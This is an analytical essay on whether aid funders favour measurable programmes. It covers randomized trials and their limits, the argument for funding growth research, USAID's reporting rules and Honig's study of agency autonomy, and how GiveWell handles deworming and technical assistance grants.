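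Ravallion suspects that trials have drawn researchers away from other work. At the World Bank, the randomized share of new impact evaluations rose from 19 per cent before 2005 to over 80 per cent in 2007–10. But the total also rose. World Bank researchers counted between one and five studies of Bank projects a year before 2005 and about 20 a year afterwards. If the two sets of figures cover roughly the same studies, the Bank was still producing up to four non-randomized studies a year, about the most it could have produced before. The trials seem mainly to have added to other evaluations rather than replaced them. There could still have been a loss, because the same money and talent might have gone into studying roads.

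Ravallion also suspects that trials worsen a bias towards short-term results, but says he has seen no evidence on how evaluations are spread across projects with quick and slow benefits. He found long-term evaluations hard to organise at the World Bank with or without randomization. A trial can run for decades if someone pays to keep tracking the participants and the comparison group doesn't get the programme in the meantime. Those conditions are hard to meet, but some researchers met them in the nine long trials used to test the surrogate index.

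The focus on the social sectors has eased somewhat. Manning and colleagues observe that impact evaluation has grown in other sectors, and the World Bank's ieConnect programme studies transport and runs experiments on matters such as fares. Ravallion would go further and choose which policies to evaluate before choosing a method, perhaps even picking the policies at random. Researchers would then run a trial only if it suited the policy, and otherwise use another method.

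### Who and where the trials cover

Selection also happens within the sectors that trials cover. A trial gives an unbiased estimate of the effect on the people in it, but those people may differ from the ones a funder wants to help.

Often, some people who are offered a programme decline it. Economists then divide the difference in average outcomes between the group offered the programme and the group not offered it by the difference in take-up. Suppose an offer of training raises the first group's average income by $10, and 40 per cent of that group take the training while nobody in the second group does. The estimated gain is $10 / 0.4, or $25 per trainee. This figure applies only to people who took the training because of the offer. Those who turned it down might have gained less, or nothing.

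Angus Deaton, another Nobel laureate, objected in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010) to the way economists treat estimates of this kind. He thought the problem went beyond the streetlight effect, because the man in the joke at least remembers that he is looking for his money. Economists, in Deaton's view, let the light fall wherever it happened to and then claimed that whatever it lit up was what they had wanted to find. His immediate target was a wider family of statistical methods that includes the calculation above.

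The choice of partner matters too. Researchers often work with charities because governments are wary of experiments, and researchers' connections with local charities influence which countries they work in. Kenya has had more impact evaluations per head than any other country. In one trial there, a charity gave randomly chosen schools money to hire an extra teacher on a short-term contract. These teachers' pupils did significantly better in tests than pupils taught by regular civil servants. Other researchers later repeated the trial on a larger scale, with the charity running the scheme in some schools and the government in others. Pupils gained only where the charity ran it, so a ministry that had relied on the first trial would have paid for the contracts without getting the benefit.

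Hunt Allcott measured this kind of selection in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015). The company Opower sends American households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours', and it had tested the reports in 111 trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had signed up first, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had more energy to save. A funder who averaged the first ten trials would therefore overestimate the savings elsewhere, even if each trial was accurate for its own site.

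Eva Vivalt found signs in development research of a problem similar to the one with Opower's American programme. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020) compares results from hundreds of studies of 20 types of programme. The effects of the same type of programme varied widely between studies, and government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after accounting for study size.

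Some of this variation is due to chance. Ravallion cites an analysis by Rachael Meager of seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor people), which attributed about 60 per cent of the differences between their results to chance. A policymaker can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the place and how much from chance. Of 54 development trials published in eight economics journals between 2009 and 2014, most did not discuss the main reasons why the result might not hold elsewhere.

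In the earlier example of Projects M and H, the value of M's assessable effects was certain, but a funder who takes that value from a charity's trial in another district has only an estimate. The funder needs to shrink it towards what such programmes usually achieve at full scale, and Vivalt's evidence suggests they achieve less when a government runs them. This narrows the advantage of tested programmes over untested ones but does not remove it, because a funder with results from several places still knows more about a programme than one with no results at all.

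### What trials have settled

Trials have also changed minds on questions that divided experts. In the early 2000s, aid workers argued over whether to charge poor people for health products. Supporters of a small fee expected people to waste free products, while opponents expected even a small fee to put many people off. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested this in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010) by randomly varying the price of bed nets at Kenyan antenatal clinics. Raising the price from nothing to $0.60 cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points. Women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who got them free. Kremer and Edward Miguel had found in *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007) that a small fee for deworming drugs cut take-up by about 80 per cent.

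These results made a strong case for giving away preventive products such as nets, and the large net campaigns that GiveWell funds give them to families for free. Each side in the dispute had a reasonable theory, and observation alone might never have settled it, because clinics that charge differ in other ways from clinics that don't. The trials also show that researchers can randomize a charge, at least when a charity sets the price, although they still can't randomize a national tax.

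Researchers have also begun to measure effects that earlier trials left out. A standard complaint about cash transfers was that they might raise prices and so harm neighbours who received nothing. Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues tested for this in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part and varied how many did in each area. This let them compare villages that had many recipients nearby with villages that had few.

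The transfers came to more than 15 per cent of the local economy's annual output. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average, and households and firms that received no transfer also gained. Each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by an estimated $2.50. As with bed nets, a trial that only compared recipients with their neighbours would have understated the benefits.

That extends what trials can assess, because it produced an estimate of a side effect that people had previously only argued about. But it answers only part of Ravallion's objection. The programme still gave a private good to households, and its success is little evidence of how a country might reform its courts or ports.

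### The case for growth

John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt made the most ambitious version of the argument against testable programmes in *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020). They wrote it for the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time. They argued that research and advocacy for economic growth could do far more for poor people than charities whose programmes have passed trials. Much of the argument comes from Lant Pritchett, a development economist who has called the turn to trials "madness".

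Pritchett's objection starts from the history of countries that escaped mass poverty. They did so through decades of growth, and the programmes that economists test played almost no part. When researchers asked 4,000 people in three Indian states how they had left poverty, only three named help from a charity. Across countries, median income predicts nearly all the variation in poverty rates. Differences in how well anti-poverty programmes work at a given level of income account for at most 1.2 per cent of the variation.

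These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Halstead and Hillebrandt concede that people may not notice help such as iodised salt, whose benefits are hard to see. A programme that no country has run on a large scale will also explain little of the variation between countries, even if it works very well. The 1.2 per cent measures the past effects of such programmes, but a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve.

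Pritchett's comparison of costs is more direct. His benchmark is the Graduation programme, which gives very poor families training, livestock or other assets, and support while they get started. Trials in six countries suggest that each $1 spent on the programme yields about $1.60 in benefits. At that rate, spending $1 billion in Ethiopia, which has about 100 million people, would yield benefits of about $16 per person.

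Against this Pritchett sets a think tank in Delhi, the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations, which the Ford Foundation helped to create. India opened up its economy in the 1990s, and its growth accelerated in 1993 and again in 2002. Pritchett puts the extra output at $3.6 trillion, and supposes that Ford gave $36 million. In the optimistic case, the grant raised the chance of getting an effective think tank by 50 per cent, and the think tank raised the chance of the reforms by 10 per cent. The expected benefit is then

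0.5 × 0.1 × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion

or $5,000 for every dollar. In the pessimistic case the two figures are 10 per cent and 1 per cent, and the grant still returns $3.6 billion, or $100 for every dollar.

With stakes this large, the chance of success hardly needs to be more than zero. To match the Graduation programme, the $36 million would have to produce $57.6 million in expected benefits, and a chance of about 1 in 60,000 of bringing about the boom would be enough. (The real threshold is higher, because a dollar means more to a very poor family than to the average person in a growing economy.)

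However, Pritchett guessed the 50 and 10 per cent, and even the pessimistic pair, and he chose the case knowing that India's growth was among the most valuable episodes of its kind anywhere. A foundation deciding today which think tank to support needs the average result for all such grants, including those to institutes whose advice nobody took. Treating the greatest success as typical greatly overstates the result to expect, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

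The sum also leaves out harm. A commenter on the post pointed out that economists' advice has sometimes gone badly, and that a think tank may win an argument for the wrong policy. If a think tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the boom, as in the pessimistic case, and the same chance of causing an equally large slump, its expected benefit is zero, whether the stake is $3.6 million or $3.6 trillion. The risk is plausible, since Pritchett estimates that the world's 20 largest slowdowns cost $35 trillion, while its 20 largest accelerations gained $30 trillion.

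Halstead and Hillebrandt reply that critics can't claim both that advocacy has no effect and that it might do serious harm. But a critic can consistently hold that economists do influence governments, and that their influence is harmful about as often as it is helpful. Halstead and Hillebrandt's stronger reply is that living standards have risen enormously since 1950, so the average effect of economic policymaking in that time was probably good. It is still uncertain how much economists contributed to that rise and how much the next grant would contribute.

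The same doubt applies to their largest example. They calculate that if the whole economics profession cost $300 billion over 50 years, raising the chance of China's reforms by only 4 percentage points would have been enough for it to beat the Graduation programme. Another commenter objected that China might well have reformed after Mao's death without any foreign economists. On that view, the profession deserves credit only for making the reforms more likely or better, and both contributions may have been small.

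Banerjee and Duflo reply that economists don't know how to make a country grow. In *How Poverty Ends* (2020), they argue that many of the great successes of recent decades came from tackling particular problems directly. For example, far fewer young children now die even in some very poor countries that have grown slowly, thanks mostly to vaccination, newborn care and malaria prevention. Policies like these have measurable objectives, so governments can drop the ones that fail.

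Pritchett thinks this is far too pessimistic. The governments of China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia said they were changing their policies to grow faster, and their economies then did. He calls it stubborn to attribute all of that to luck. He also cites evidence that economists can predict collapses better than booms, and gives the example of Venezuela, whose leaders ignored accurate warnings. If he is right, growth economists may be most useful for talking governments out of disastrous policies. That would still be hard to test in a randomized trial, but it requires much less of economic theory than starting a boom does.

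Nearly everyone accepts that growth is valuable, so the disagreement is mainly about whether an outsider with a few million dollars can predictably increase it. Halstead and Hillebrandt thought that about four person-years of research would find opportunities to do so that were substantially better than GiveWell's top charities, but they did not claim to have found one already. One commenter guessed that the odds of the research succeeding were below even. Under a second set of assumptions, Halstead and Hillebrandt's own spreadsheet put the two approaches at about the same order of effectiveness. Their argument is good enough to justify the research, but it falls well short of showing that donors should already have moved their money.

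### Electricity for homes or for businesses

The dispute resumed in 2026, after the US government had dismantled its aid agency, USAID. Todd Moss, an energy policy specialist, wrote that trials had "pretty much overtaken" development economics and complained that they could not answer the questions that matter most. He gave the example of a trial that connected rural homes to the electricity grid, whose disappointing result he considered obvious in advance. Moss argued that countries get rich when businesses have cheap and reliable power, and that no firm would volunteer for blackouts as part of a trial.

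Karlan, who had been USAID's chief economist, replied that plenty of experts had not found the result obvious. He also doubted that supplying businesses with electricity would be enough. Firms may also need loans to buy machines, roads to reach customers, or technicians to make repairs, and a government that learns this only after electrifying the whole country will have wasted a lot of money. Since no government can connect every town at once, Karlan suggested choosing the order at random and comparing the towns that get electricity early with those still waiting.

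Randomizing the order in which towns are connected is a clever answer to the claim that nobody can randomize infrastructure, but it has limits. The comparison ends when the last towns are connected, so it measures the early effects of electricity better than the late ones. Firms may also move from the waiting towns to the connected ones, which would make power look more valuable to the country than it is. And a minister may have good reasons to connect the most promising towns first.

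Karlan conceded that trials of single programmes can't tell a finance minister how to make a country rich, but said that macroeconomists can't either. In his view, they can explain afterwards why South Korea grew rich and Bolivia did not, but they failed to predict it. This is a fair point against anyone who presents growth policy as settled science, but it doesn't refute Pritchett's arithmetic, which holds even if growth advice is only slightly better than chance.

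### What donors and governments fund

Sectors with few impact evaluations still receive a large share of aid. In Gaarder's figures, government reform, transport and energy together had about 7 per cent of the impact evaluations but received about 35 per cent of the money. If donors as a whole had refused to fund unevaluated work, those sectors would have received far less. Most aid projects never undergo an impact evaluation. Even after the World Bank tried to do more of them, they covered only about 10 per cent of its projects. Donors might have spent still more on the rarely evaluated sectors if trials had never become popular, but nobody has shown that they would have.

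The charge fits some smaller funders better. According to Halstead and Hillebrandt, GiveWell moved $161 million in 2018 to charities whose programmes were supported by trials. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly $180 billion spent on aid worldwide each year. A bias at GiveWell could therefore matter a great deal to its donors but have little effect on aid spending as a whole.

Governments have occasionally acted on a trial's results on a large scale. In 1997 Mexico began a randomized evaluation of Progresa, which paid poor families on condition that they sent their children to school and to health check-ups. The results were generally good, and Ravallion says they influenced the spread of similar payments to more than 50 countries. Other trials had no apparent effect on policy. Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, struggled to name one that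 had helped him with the policy questions he faced.

Many impact evaluations would be of little use even to a funder who wanted to rank programmes by their measured effects. Kaufman and colleagues report that only about one in five includes any evidence on costs, which is needed to work out how much good a programme does per dollar. They conclude that governments and aid agencies still make too little use of impact evaluations, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that these studies determine where the money goes.

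The clearest claim that evidence moved a large sum comes from Karlan, who says he shifted $1.7 billion of USAID's spending, about 1 per cent of a year's global aid, towards more cost-effective programmes. The figure is his own, and he does not break it down, so readers can't tell which programmes lost the money. Ranking programmes by their assessable effects was probably sound if the money moved from one way of teaching children to read to a better one, but it could have been wrong if the money moved from strengthening ministries to handing out cash or bed nets.

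## Reporting demands on foreign aid agencies

Karlan used evidence of what programmes achieved to move USAID's money. But aid agencies collect most of their figures to show politicians that their staff are doing what they promised. These figures can favour measurable work even if nobody uses them to choose between programmes, because staff tend to spend their time on whatever raises the numbers their superiors look at.

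### Ten hours and two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose an aid official has ten hours a week to divide between vaccinating children and training the staff of a health ministry. Each hour of vaccinating does 3 units of good. The first five hours of training do 6 units each and any further hours do 1 each, because the staff learn the most useful things first. The best split is five hours on each task, which does 15 + 30 = 45 units of good. An official who earns a fixed salary and likes both tasks equally will agree to divide the week that way.

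Now suppose the agency pays a bonus for each vaccination. It can't do the same for training, because it can't measure what the ministry has learned. The official now loses an hour's bonus for every hour of training, so he or she spends all ten hours vaccinating, which does only 30 units of good. Even if the bonus persuades the official to work twelve hours, the total is 36. But an agency that looks only at vaccinations sees its results rise from 15 to 36. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but without the false counting that occurred in Vietnam.

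Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if a job is worthless without an unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed salary and no bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for the employee's time.

The result depends on people doing some work without a bonus. If the official would do nothing for a fixed salary, the agency would be better off paying a bonus for vaccinations. The tasks must also compete with each other. If vaccinating children alongside the ministry's nurses made the nurses easier to train, the bonus could encourage training too.

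Few aid officials earn a bonus per vaccination, but promotions, budgets and the fear of a hostile audit can have a similar effect.

### Natsios and the "counter-bureaucracy"

The best-known complaint about USAID's reporting rules is *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (Natsios, 2010), by Andrew Natsios, who ran the agency in the early 2000s. Natsios claimed that the programmes that are easiest to measure precisely are the least "transformational". He blamed these rules on what he called the counter-bureaucracy, the bodies that oversee the rest of the government, including USAID's Inspector General, the White House budget office, and the auditors and oversight committees of Congress. He traced their methods to Robert McNamara, whose budgeting system President Johnson extended from the Pentagon to the whole executive branch.

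Natsios used "transformational" mainly to describe work that builds institutions that survive after the aid ends and persuades governments to change their policies. Such work takes years and depends on other people's decisions, so his claim that it is hard to measure is partly true by definition. He called the claim a central principle of development theory, but he did not rank programmes by how measurable they were and compare their results. He also did not show that training a ministry does more good than spending the same money on vaccinations.

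Natsios had better evidence that the money had moved. Health programmes grew from about 6 per cent of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8 per cent in 2009, or only 4 per cent excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. Natsios attributed the growth in health spending mainly to its results being easier to measure, but he also mentioned its political appeal and did not try to separate the two effects. Health programmes face little organised opposition, while American farm groups oppose aid to foreign farmers, and powerful people in poor countries resist political reform. The United States had also begun a very large programme against AIDS in those years, when the epidemic was killing millions.

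Natsios also blamed the decline of USAID's scholarship programme, which the agency's staff considered its most successful, on demands for measurable outcomes. He put the number of scholarships at 17,000 to 18,000 "in the 1980s" and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010. If the first figure covers the whole decade, the fall was much smaller than it looks.

Some of Natsios's other examples suggest that the problem was impatience rather than measurement. In late 2001 he asked USAID's health staff how soon a planned network of Afghan clinics would show results, and they said at least six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 per cent, though he did not show how much of the fall was due to the clinics. He also cited a study of USAID's spending on democracy between 1985 and 2005. It found that the spending raised countries' scores on standard democracy indices,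 and that part of the gain came only in the year after the spending.

Both results could be measured, but not as soon as the overseers wanted. Brian Atwood, who ran USAID for most of the 1990s, told Natsios that the Inspector General expected goals every six months for work that could need five to ten years. Atwood had himself introduced performance measures faster than a 1993 law required, hoping that good figures would defeat the State Department's attempt to absorb USAID. USAID ranked first among 24 federal departments and agencies for the quality of its performance reports, but critics still complained that it could not demonstrate results.

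Natsios's account of Afghan schools is an argument for a better measure. Defense Department officials wanted to judge progress by the number of school buildings, while USAID wanted to count pupils, textbooks and trained teachers who turned up for work. The American military built schools quickly, but the Afghan education ministry often did not staff them. USAID's figures would have shown this failure, although, as Natsios conceded, they would not have shown whether the children were learning.

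### Honig's test

The political scientist Dan Honig tested whether tight control makes aid projects less successful. For his working paper *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2014), which preceded his 2018 book of the same name, he assembled ratings of 14,610 projects by nine aid agencies, including the World Bank, the European Commission and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). The main analysis in *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) covers 9,312 projects from 1994 or later in 140 countries.

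Honig estimated how much freedom each agency gave its field staff by averaging five indicators from surveys that monitored an international agreement on aid, because he had no direct measure. Two reflect how secure an agency is at home: whether its aid comes free of rules about buying the donor country's goods, and how closely its spending matches its forecasts. The other three reflect how far the agency trusts recipient governments to manage money, buy supplies and run projects through their own systems. The nine agencies scored between 0.56 (the European Commission) and 0.80 (DFID) on a scale from 0 to 1.

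The scores correlated fairly well (0.73) with the opinions of 28 aid experts. But none of the five indicators counts reports or targets, so the study tests Natsios's complaint only indirectly.

All nine agencies had less success in fragile states, which Honig used as a stand-in for unpredictable settings. The decline was much smaller for the more autonomous agencies. The least autonomous agency's predicted rating is more than half a point lower, on a six-point scale, in a fragile country such as Nigeria than in a fairly stable one such as Armenia, while the most autonomous agency's is only about 0.06 lower. Honig argues that this is because field staff in unpredictable places learn things that headquarters can't, and need the freedom to act on them. Because agencies use different standards, the ratings can't show whether autonomous agencies do better overall.

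The type of task mattered too. In the 2014 paper, Honig found no link between autonomy and success in construction or in services that outsiders can easily check. In related administrative work, such as managing transport policy rather than building roads, autonomy helped more as countries became more fragile. However, the largest estimate comes from only 39 projects. Aid records also put vaccination in the same category as nutrition, nursing and rural health systems, so Honig could not compare vaccinating children with training a ministry.

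### Agencies that rate their own projects

The agencies supplied the ratings, which came from their own staff, their evaluation offices or outside contractors. If an agency rated all its projects leniently, that would not affect the result, because Honig compared each agency only with itself. But the result would be wrong if autonomous agencies were especially lenient about projects in fragile states.

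Honig found the same pattern after controlling for who rated the projects. He also read the files of about a dozen World Bank projects without knowing their ratings and scored the projects himself. His scores never differed from the existing ratings by more than one point. This supports the World Bank's ratings but is little evidence about those of the other eight agencies. An agency with rigid targets might also mark a project down for missing targets that events had made pointless, even if the project did some good. The ratings would then exaggerate the harm done by tight control.

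The small number of agencies is a more serious weakness. In Honig's data, DFID was by far the most autonomous of the nine agencies, and its ratings barely fell as countries became more fragile. Among the other eight, there is no clear relationship between autonomy and how steeply ratings fell. The Asian Development Bank had the third-highest autonomy score but the steepest decline, while the European Commission had the lowest score but a milder decline than five of the others. Honig's main result survived many statistical checks, but much of it may reflect something particular to DFID.

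USAID is not in these statistics because it did not give its projects overall ratings. It ranked 30th for autonomy among the 33 agencies with scores, and none of the ten lowest-ranked agencies is in the sample. Honig therefore compared USAID with DFID in eight case studies in Liberia and South Africa.

### Two agencies with the same aim

In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID were both trying to improve local government in South Africa. USAID at first decided against placing advisers in town halls, partly because their work would be hard to measure consistently. Instead, it sent trainers to hold sessions of up to a day, and counted the sessions and the people who came. One person involved described this as counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals.

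People who had worked on the USAID project told Honig that the training achieved very little. DFID's advisers often changed how a municipality worked, although Honig did not consider their project an overwhelming success. USAID's choice is good evidence for the multitask model, because the difficulty of measuring the advisers' work influenced it. The case is weaker evidence about value for money, since an adviser who stays two years presumably costs far more than a day's training.

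A case from Liberia is closer to the choice between bed nets and ministry reform. In 2006 the country's health ministry had not produced a financial statement for more than a decade. The minister asked USAID to help set up an office of financial management. USAID declined, and later offered help only after the American ambassador intervened. DFID agreed to help, and its staff soon judged that the wrong people were running the office and had them replaced, before there was any data on its performance. By 2014, according to Honig, the office was thriving. Better accounts are only a step towards better health, and the case does not show how many lives they saved.

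### When strict measurement works

Honig thinks targets may work better than judgement for tasks such as building power lines, where an inspector can check each stage. He also cites Bill Gates's argument that health agencies should measure how many children their vaccination drives reach rather than just send out health workers.

Strict measurement has worked in some schools. In rural Rajasthan, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested a scheme that paid teachers by the number of days they attended, which teachers proved with dated photographs. Teacher absence fell by about half, and pupils' test scores rose. In Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested bonuses for teachers whose pupils improved in maths and language. The pupils also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, although critics of such bonuses would expect teachers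 to neglect those subjects.

These results are consistent with the multitask model. A teacher who is often absent can respond to a bonus by working more, without taking time from other tasks, and a child who reads better can learn more science. But an aid official who already works a full week has to take any extra hours for vaccination from another task.

Overseers may prefer tight control even where it does harm. A comment on MandE News' *Navigation by Judgment*, a web page about Honig's book, points out that mistakes from too little control are easy to see, while the loss usually goes unnoticed when too much control stops people from doing useful things. Such losses are unassessed effects of the reporting rules.

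In a review of the book, Pritchett distinguishes accountability through accounting from accountability through an account, which is a story that officials tell people who are owed an explanation. DFID's advisers in South Africa did something similar to the second, since their reports relied less on figures that an outsider could verify. But a story is easier to embellish than an attendance list.

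Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. An aid agency could set targets for a team that vaccinates children and pay a second team a fixed salary to train ministry staff. The trainers would have no reason to neglect their work, but they could still lose their budget if Congress compared the two teams by their figures.

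## GiveWell and the defence of funding what can be tested

GiveWell deliberately built its reputation on programmes with measurable results. In 2011 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote *In defense of the streetlight effect* in reply to Ravallion's charge that economists evaluate an unrepresentative set of projects. Karnofsky accepted that the move to better evaluations might bias which programmes people study, and even which ones they carry out, but he still thought the move was good.

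### Karnofsky's four arguments

Most of the studies Karnofsky had come across used such doubtful methods that they taught him little, and many of the exceptions were randomized trials. He therefore wanted researchers to stick to questions they could answer well, however important other questions were.

He had reason to distrust published figures. In the same year, GiveWell found errors that had thrown off the World Health Organization's estimates of the cost-effectiveness of deworming by a factor of about 100. But as one commenter, Jonah S, pointed out, the argument depends on how bad the methods in a particular field are. Some methods other than trials are also good, and GiveWell now uses them itself. Its staff checked a bed net campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by comparing children born just before nets reached their province with children born just after.

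Karnofsky's second argument was that research in fields where people do it well brings benefits in unexpected areas. He guessed that work on cheap, convenient contraceptives had done more for women's equality in poor countries than studies of equality had. He also suggested that the technology behind the internet may have done more for political engagement in America than research on the subject.

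These examples, like Pritchett's Indian think tank, are successes picked with hindsight. They also fit poorly with a preference for measurable effects. Someone judging contraceptive research by its assessable effects would have counted the pregnancies it prevented and left out its effect on equality, and nobody could have estimated the internet's political effects in advance. The examples are a good reason to work on problems that people know how to solve, but the solutions to those problems aren't always easy to measure.

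Karnofsky then turned to the joke about the man under the lamp. The man is looking for one lost thing, but a donor can choose among many good projects, some of which can be assessed and some of which can't. A donor who funds only the ones that can be assessed can therefore still do a lot of good. This argument holds if the projects are about equally valuable and some of the assessable ones still need funding.

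A commenter called Eric asked what happens if the problem without a tested solution is "vastly larger" than the one with a solution. He mentioned pandemics, genocide, climate change and AIDS before any treatment existed. Karnofsky called the reasoning sound, but he agreed with Eric's concession that few problems are ten times worse than malaria, AIDS or extreme poverty. He added that GiveWell's individual donors were less able than governments and major donors to take big risks.

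The reply is only partly convincing. Covid-19 later killed several million people a year at its height, while malaria kills fewer than a million. However, a problem ten times as large is still a worse choice if a dollar solves only a twentieth as large a share of it. To reject the larger problem for that reason, a funder needs at least a rough estimate of what a dollar would do, and a funder who considers only work whose effects can be tested never tries to make one.

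Karnofsky allowed an exception for programmes so obviously beneficial that donors should pay for them without an evaluation, though people disagree about what is obvious, as Moss and Karlan did over rural electricity. He thought programmes that needed an evaluation but could not have one should get less emphasis, "even if they might be helpful". He therefore accepted the streetlight effect but avoided the McNamara fallacy, because he never claimed that being untestable made a programme unimportant.

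### Deworming and its discount

In practice GiveWell has not confined itself to quick or certain results. The best example is mass deworming, in which schools or communities give everyone drugs that kill parasitic worms, without first testing who is infected, for about $0.50 a person. GiveWell's *Combination Deworming (Mass Drug Administration Targeting Both Schistosomiasis and Soil-Transmitted Helminths)* (2013, last updated 2025) finds little effect on health. Children gain about 0.1 kg, and the evidence for other short-term benefits is weak. A funder who counted only those effects would have lost interest in deworming years ago.

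The case for deworming rests mainly on one experiment in Kenya, in which Miguel and Kremer treated some schools earlier than others. Children at the earlier schools got an average of 2.4 extra years of treatment. After ten years they were working and earning more than the others. *The Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming in Kenya* (Kremer 2020) reported that after twenty years their consumption was 10 per cent higher and their total earnings 7 per cent higher. The version published in 2021 raised the consumption figure to 14 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference in earnings (p = 0.30), and the result for consumption just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

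Walker, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, followed the participants' children. Deaths before age five were 22 per cent lower among the children of those who had received the extra treatment, or 17 fewer per 1,000 births. If this finding is correct, it is a large benefit that no evaluation in the 1990s could have included.

GiveWell counts the income gains but cuts them heavily. GiveWell pools three rounds of follow-up surveys, which together suggest that deworming raised incomes by about 11 per cent. It then multiplies this by 0.13, which leaves 1.4 per cent. The multiplier is a form of shrinkage. GiveWell's prior was that deworming in that trial might plausibly raise income by about 1 per cent, and the trial moves it only slightly from there. GiveWell calls the method informal, but its figures imply that the trial gets about 4 per cent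 of the weight and the prior gets the rest:

0.04 × 10.9 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 1.4

Even this small gain can justify a cheap pill, because GiveWell assumes the gain lasts for 40 years of working life. A person who would otherwise have earned $1,000 a year (an invented figure) would gain $14 a year, or $560 in all, before any allowance for the delay.

The Kenyan children also had much heavier infections than most children in deworming programmes today, so GiveWell makes a second adjustment for that. The result is very sensitive to this adjustment. When GiveWell revised it, the estimate for the END Fund, a deworming charity, rose from 4.8 to 10.5 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, GiveWell's standard benchmark. Most of the increase came from Angola.

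About two-thirds of the 1.4 per cent comes from the prior and a third from the trial. GiveWell was therefore willing to fund deworming largely on a judgement about what such a programme could plausibly achieve, and in principle it could make the same kind of judgement about reforming a health ministry. In practice that would be harder, because informed people might disagree by a factor of ten about a pill's effect on income, but their estimates of the reform's effect could differ by a factor of a thousand. They might even disagree about whether the reform would do good or harm.

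Uncertainty did eventually lead GiveWell to remove deworming from its top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* covers the 2022 decision, which ended a listing that began in 2013. GiveWell still rated the programmes as highly cost-effective, but it wanted to keep the list for charities it was more confident about. Deworming could still receive grants from a more flexible fund.

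GiveWell (2025) is phasing out most of its support for deworming. In Kenya, the share of children with intestinal worms fell from about 32 per cent in 2012 to 6 per cent in 2021–22, so there is less left to gain. GiveWell also cites the staff time deworming takes and "the difficulty of quantifying the benefits" of carrying on. Critics would expect the last reason, since it counts against programmes that are hard to measure, although it seems to have mattered less than the fall in infections. But nobody knows how far infections would rebound if treatment stopped, and GiveWell says it has little information on what happens to deworming programmes after its money ends.

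### Grants beyond the top charities

GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) records that GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025, with 71 per cent going to programmes other than its four top charities, up from 24 per cent the year before. This was the first year these other programmes received the majority. GiveWell attributes the change to what the top charities needed that year and says its opinion of them has not changed.

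Most of this money went to areas where evidence was already plentiful. Malaria, vaccination, malnutrition, safe water, vitamin A and iron together received 82 per cent of the total, and work on these problems mostly means delivering products that researchers have tested many times. Research, scoping and planning grants outside those areas received 5 per cent.

Technical assistance is a bigger departure. It means paying an organisation to help a government run its own health programmes, for example by forecasting how much medicine to buy. GiveWell (2026) reports recommending about $120 million of such grants in 14 countries since 2019. After the American aid cuts of 2025, it also paid for technical support units, which help health ministries find gaps in their funding, save money and compare the cost-effectiveness of programmes. These units come close to the ministry reform that a restricted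 evaluation would rule out.

*Technical Support Units*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the grants from the opposite direction. It objected that GiveWell had put $6 million into an approach with hardly any evidence behind it, and cited a 2001 review that found "scant evidence" that technical assistance improves health. GiveWell replied that great uncertainty did not rule out a grant from its All Grants Fund, which supports riskier work. It added that even good results from earlier projects might not apply to these units, because technical assistance varies so much.

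GiveWell now encourages its donors to accept that uncertainty. For three years it had offered them a choice between the All Grants Fund and a top charities fund meant for people who wanted the most certainty. In November 2026, when GiveWell was on course to grant more than $1 billion that year, its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) recommended the All Grants Fund to everyone.

### Reviews of past grants

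In 2025 GiveWell began publishing reviews that compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers the first two, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* summarises several more.

| Grant | Expected | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to carers who have children vaccinated, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
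| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers at water points | About 5 million users | About 2 million |
| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Child deaths down about 25% | About 25% |
| Results for Development: help with supplying a pneumonia drug, Tanzania | 5 times as cost-effective as cash | 9 times |

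The first three programmes had unusually good evidence, yet GiveWell's estimates for them were still wrong by factors of roughly two to five. New Incentives spent about $20 per child instead of the expected $40, partly because Nigeria's currency lost value. Vitamin A deficiency was rarer in Nigeria than GiveWell had believed, and more children were already getting supplements. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen recalled that the New Incentives grant had been close to the funding threshold, and said that turning it down would have been a mistake. A slightly higher estimate of assessable effects is therefore a poor reason to prefer one programme to another.

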